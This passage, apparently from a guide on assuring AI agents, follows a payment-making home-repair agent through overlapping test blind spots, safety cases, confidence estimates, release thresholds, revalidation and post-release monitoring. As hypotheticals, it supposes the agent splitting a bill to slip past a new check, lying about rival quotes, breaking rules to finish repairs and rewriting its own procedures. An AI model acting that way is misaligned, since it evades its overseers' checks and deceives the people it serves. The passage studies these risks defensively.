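5. The agent. If the first four hold up, look for the fault in Jeeves's code, prompts or LLM.

After making a correction, the team should rerun every method that it affects, including those that Jeeves passed before.

The order matters because a mistake in an early step can make the later comparisons meaningless. The early steps are also quick, since comparing two definitions may take only minutes. If the team starts by changing the agent, it may try to fix something that already works.

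But the procedure also gives the team four chances to explain away a bad result before anybody blames Jeeves. The team should therefore keep payments switched off until the search ends and record the reason for each correction. It should examine the favourable results just as closely, because a faulty grader could explain the 3,000 clean repairs as easily as the three disputes.

Webster and colleagues suggest using the lowest figure if the team runs out of time to resolve the conflict. If three methods estimate reliability at 92%, 98% and 93%, for example, they all support a claim of at least 92%. This rule is sensible but slightly too generous. If the 92% comes from 100 independent trials, it only supports a claim of at least about 86%.

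The lowest-figure rule doesn't work for a claim that allows no exceptions, since one confirmed breach refutes it. If the bank's records show a payment that bypassed the check, the model used in the proof must differ from the real robot.

### Shared blind spots

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they miss different faults. Suppose five methods each miss 20% of faults. If they miss faults independently, the share that all five miss is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

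Now suppose that 5% of faults are invisible to all five methods. Each method still misses 20% in total, so it misses about 16% of the visible faults. The share that all five miss is

$$0.05 + 0.95\times\left(\frac{0.15}{0.95}\right)^5 \approx 0.0501$$

This is just over 5%, more than 150 times what the share would be if the methods were independent. A sixth method with the same blind spot would make almost no difference.

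The methods used to validate Jeeves could all miss the same fault. If they all use the payment contract that sets no time limit on approvals, none will flag an outdated approval as a fault. If one LLM writes the repairers' emails, runs Jeeves and grades the results, a phrase it misunderstands may cause no visible failure. Webster and colleagues warn that if simulation and proof use the same formal model, both will repeat any errors in it. They cite a team that built its simulator and formal model separately for this reason.

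The team can list what each pair of methods has in common and then replace some of the shared parts. For instance, somebody who hasn't read the specification could write test cases after talking to owners, and an LLM from another developer could do the grading.

Planting faults in a copy of Jeeves gives a rough measure of how much the methods' blind spots overlap. If five methods each find 80% of 60 planted faults, and their misses are independent, about 0.02 faults should escape all five. If four actually do, the misses clearly aren't independent. The test probably underestimates the shared blind spot, because people can only plant faults they have thought of.

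### An assurance case for the payment claim

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence and assumptions, and it is often called a safety case when the claim is about safety. In the 1970s, a British committee found that detailed safety rules encouraged companies to comply without thinking, as Graydon and Holloway recount in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Britain therefore began requiring companies to assess their own risks and justify their precautions, and the approach spread to railways and offshore oil.

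Leading AI developers now include safety cases in their safety policies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) urges them to base their safety cases on methods that older safety-critical industries already use.

Take the claim "For household repairs costing up to $300, this version of Jeeves never pays without the owner's approval". The argument has three parts (the evidence is illustrative):

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Main assumption | Strongest objection |
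|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment passes through the check | Model checking; a search for other routes to the bank | The model includes every login that can move money | Somebody may later add a scheduled payment |
| The check refuses any payment without a matching approval | Exact component tests; a proof that allows the LLM to request anything | The running code is the code that the team tested | An approval from March may still match a bill in June |
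| In fewer than 1 in 1,000 repairs does Jeeves record an approval that the owner didn't give | 3,000 varied simulated repairs without a failure; red teaming | Simulated owners write like real ones | One LLM wrote the owners' replies and graded Jeeves's reading of them |

If all three parts hold, Jeeves makes an unapproved payment in fewer than 1 in 1,000 repairs. This is weaker than "never", so the team should either publish the weaker claim or change the design.

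The objection about the shared LLM is the most serious of the three. Suppose the LLM treats "sounds fine" as approval, both when it writes an owner's reply and when it grades Jeeves. Real owners might use the same words only to acknowledge receiving the quote, and none of the 3,000 simulations would show the difference. The team could have people label several hundred real replies, or switch to an approval button that the LLM can't press.

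Safety engineers call an objection that could undermine the argument a defeater. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme (pursue hidden goals). The company had identified some defeaters but maintained that its case would hold for the near future. According to the review, nobody can accept the remaining risk while a case has unmitigated defeaters. The review also recommends that outsiders identify a case's weakest parts before they read the developer's assessment, which might otherwise bias them. Jeeves's team could ask an outsider to look for the weakest parts of the three-part argument before showing them the team's list of objections.

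### Putting a number on confidence

Experts disagree about whether to put a number on confidence in an assurance case. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this on a small part of an argument that an AI system could not give cyber attackers significant help. The conclusion of this part depended on seven components all being true, so 95% confidence in it required about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). The researchers expect such levels to be very hard to reach, particularly for judgements about the future, but found that trying to estimate confidence can improve the argument.

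Graydon and Holloway examined twelve published techniques for calculating confidence and found that most could give implausible results. With one technique, lowering confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01% only lowered confidence that the system was safe from 90.0% to 86.4%. They want controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone uses such numbers to decide on release.

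Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, defend a more limited use of numbers. In their method, reviewers estimate confidence only after checking the logic and dealing with the defeaters. This order is their answer to examples in which many strong claims hide a weak one. If 19 claims have 99% confidence and one has 10%, the average is nearly 95%, but reviewers should have rejected the weak claim before calculating it.

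Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that multiplying confidence, as in the seven-part example, is usually too pessimistic. Two methods can support the same claim and increase confidence in it. If testing gives 95% confidence and code analysis gives 90%, the doubts are 5% and 10%. If the methods are independent, the combined doubt is 0.5%. If the analysis addresses only concerns that testing has already eliminated, confidence stays at 95%.

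This reply deals with the worst examples, but it relies on reviewers to notice the weak claim and doesn't provide the experiments that Graydon and Holloway want. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves describe the estimates as subjective. Jeeves's team could reasonably use them to find out which doubt matters most, but shouldn't release the robot just because a calculation gives 96%.

One of Bloomfield and Rushby's formulas is useful for comparing doubts:

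$$R = P_{\text{ok}}R_{\text{ok}} + (1-P_{\text{ok}})R_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here *P*ₒₖ is the probability that the argument is right, and the two *R* terms on the right-hand side are the risks if it is right and if it is wrong. Suppose the team is 95% confident in the payment argument, which puts unauthorised payments at 1 in 1,000 repairs, and guesses that the rate would be 1 in 50 if the argument were wrong. The overall rate is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00195, or about 1 in 500 (again illustrative). Slightly more than half of this comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong, so studying how real owners write would probably help more than running another 3,000 repairs with the same simulated owners.

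### Deciding on release

Jeeves needs to pass all its claims before release, because a high score on one cannot offset a failure on another. Suppose the team compares two versions, using the least favourable end of the 95% interval for each illustrative figure:

| Measure | Threshold | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs completed | At least 90% | 98% | 91% |
| Unauthorised payments per 1,000 repairs | Fewer than 1 | 4 | 0.9 |
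| Unacceptable instructions declined | At least 95% | 99% | 96% |
| Planted errors that owners catch | At least 80% | 90% | 81% |

Only version B is fit for release, even though version A is better on three of the four measures and would probably have the higher average score. A family that loses $240 doesn't benefit when other families' dishwashers work.

Greater capability can also increase the harm, since a robot that completes more repairs makes more payments. It may also complete more repairs because it breaks rules. Once every claim has passed, the team can trade one benefit for another, for example by accepting slower repairs to reduce cost.

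If the payment claim fails, the team can release a more limited Jeeves that finds repairers and compares quotes but leaves the owner to pay. This version needs no bank login, which removes most of the payment risk. The team would have to test the completion rate again, because owners might forget to pay and the repairer might then not come. When deciding which abilities to switch on, the team should treat an untested claim as a failed one.

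People who did not build Jeeves should also judge it. Hsu and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence: an organisation's description of its agent, the organisation's own tests, and tests by a qualified independent assessor. Families can't run 3,000 repairs themselves, so the release notice should give the level of evidence for each claim.

### What each change invalidates

A release decision applies only to the version and conditions that the team tested. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional assurance cases assume a relatively stable system, stable evidence and a process of change that people manage. Autonomous AI systems challenge all three assumptions. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retesting the parts it affects. For Jeeves, that could mean:

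| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that still holds | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new LLM | Simulated repairs, benchmark scores and red-team results; the grader's measured error rates on Jeeves | Exact tests of the payment check; proofs that allow any LLM output | All tests that involve the LLM; user studies, if its proposals or mistakes differ |
| A new tool, such as scheduled payments | The proof that every payment passes through the check; red-team results | Exact tests of unchanged code | Model checking with the new tool; the search for other routes; attacks through the tool |
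| Grown memory | Simulations that began with little or no memory | Proofs about the payment check, if approvals are stored separately | Repairs with a copy of a year-old memory; attacks that plant false memories |
| New users, such as a lodger or an elderly parent | User studies and simulated replies based on different people | Exact tests and proofs about the code | Tests of error-catching and stopping with similar people; approval messages in their style |

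A new safeguard also needs testing. Huang replayed the recorded runs with a software gate that refused to restore a line after its contract had ended. The gate blocked all 30 forbidden attempts, but the recordings couldn't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, so Huang doesn't apply the results for the other 19 rules to the version with the gate. Similarly, if a new check stops Jeeves from paying a $400 bill, Jeeves might ask the repairer to split it into two bills of $200. The team can only find out whether it would by running new simulations.

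Memory is harder to manage than a software update because it grows without anyone deciding to change it. The team therefore needs an expiry date for its evidence as well as a list of changes that invalidate it. Hsu and colleagues propose both, and mention that claims could lapse automatically unless someone renews them with fresh evidence. Mirto and colleagues found little research on how long evidence stays valid. Until there is more, the team could choose a cautious interval, such as six months, then shorten it if retests keep finding problems or lengthen it if they never find any.

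Some agents also change their own instructions or learned parameters. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each lasting change as a new version that needs testing. For example, if Jeeves writes itself a new procedure for negotiating with repairers, the harness should keep that procedure switched off until the team approves it.

Running 3,000 repairs for every new LLM may be expensive. The team can start with the few hundred cases that caused the most trouble before, since one serious failure may be enough to reject the new version. If the new version passes, the team still has to run the full set to support the claim of fewer than 1 serious failure in 1,000 repairs. Where possible, the team should also use an LLM version that the provider can't change without notice. Otherwise, it should run the same small set of tasks every day and look for changes in the results.

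### Watching the agent after release

Unauthorised payments are too rare to serve as an early warning. Suppose 1,000 households each need four repairs a year, and Jeeves makes an unauthorised payment in one of every 1,000 repairs. The team would expect one such payment per quarter. If the rate tripled, it would expect three, but about 8% of quarters would have three or more even at the original rate.

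Payment requests that the check refuses are more common and therefore more useful as a warning. If the check refused a request in 2% of test repairs and then refuses a request in 12 of the next 200 repairs (6%), the chance of seeing 12 or more at the old rate is less than 1 in 1,000. Nobody has lost money yet, but the LLM, the repairers or the owners are behaving differently, and the team has time to find out why.

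The team should also watch:

- Bank records. A separate program should compare every payment with the approvals, without relying on Jeeves's own report.
- The assumptions behind proofs. Ferrando and colleagues suggest pairing the monitor that checks these with a failsafe. In Jeeves, the failsafe could pause payments if an unfamiliar device sends an approval.
- How owners approve. Hsu and colleagues recommend tracking how long people take to approve proposals and how often they edit or reject them. If an owner approves every quote within two seconds, Jeeves could ask the owner to type in the amount.
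- The tasks that owners request. If a third of the repairs turn out to be for boilers, the team should add boiler repairs to its tests in the same proportion.
- Complaints from repairers and other household members as well as owners. A repairer may be the first to notice that Jeeves has started lying about rival quotes.

Before release, the team should also decide which events will stop payments. If a payment bypasses the check, the first part of the assurance case is false, and payments should stop in every household until the team has fixed the flaw that allowed it. If Jeeves misreads a single approval, the team should refund the owner and count the error towards the limit of 1 in 1,000. It should pause payments if the errors exceed a number set in advance. These rules are much harder to agree on after release, when every pause inconveniences customers and somebody can argue that the latest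 payment was a special case.
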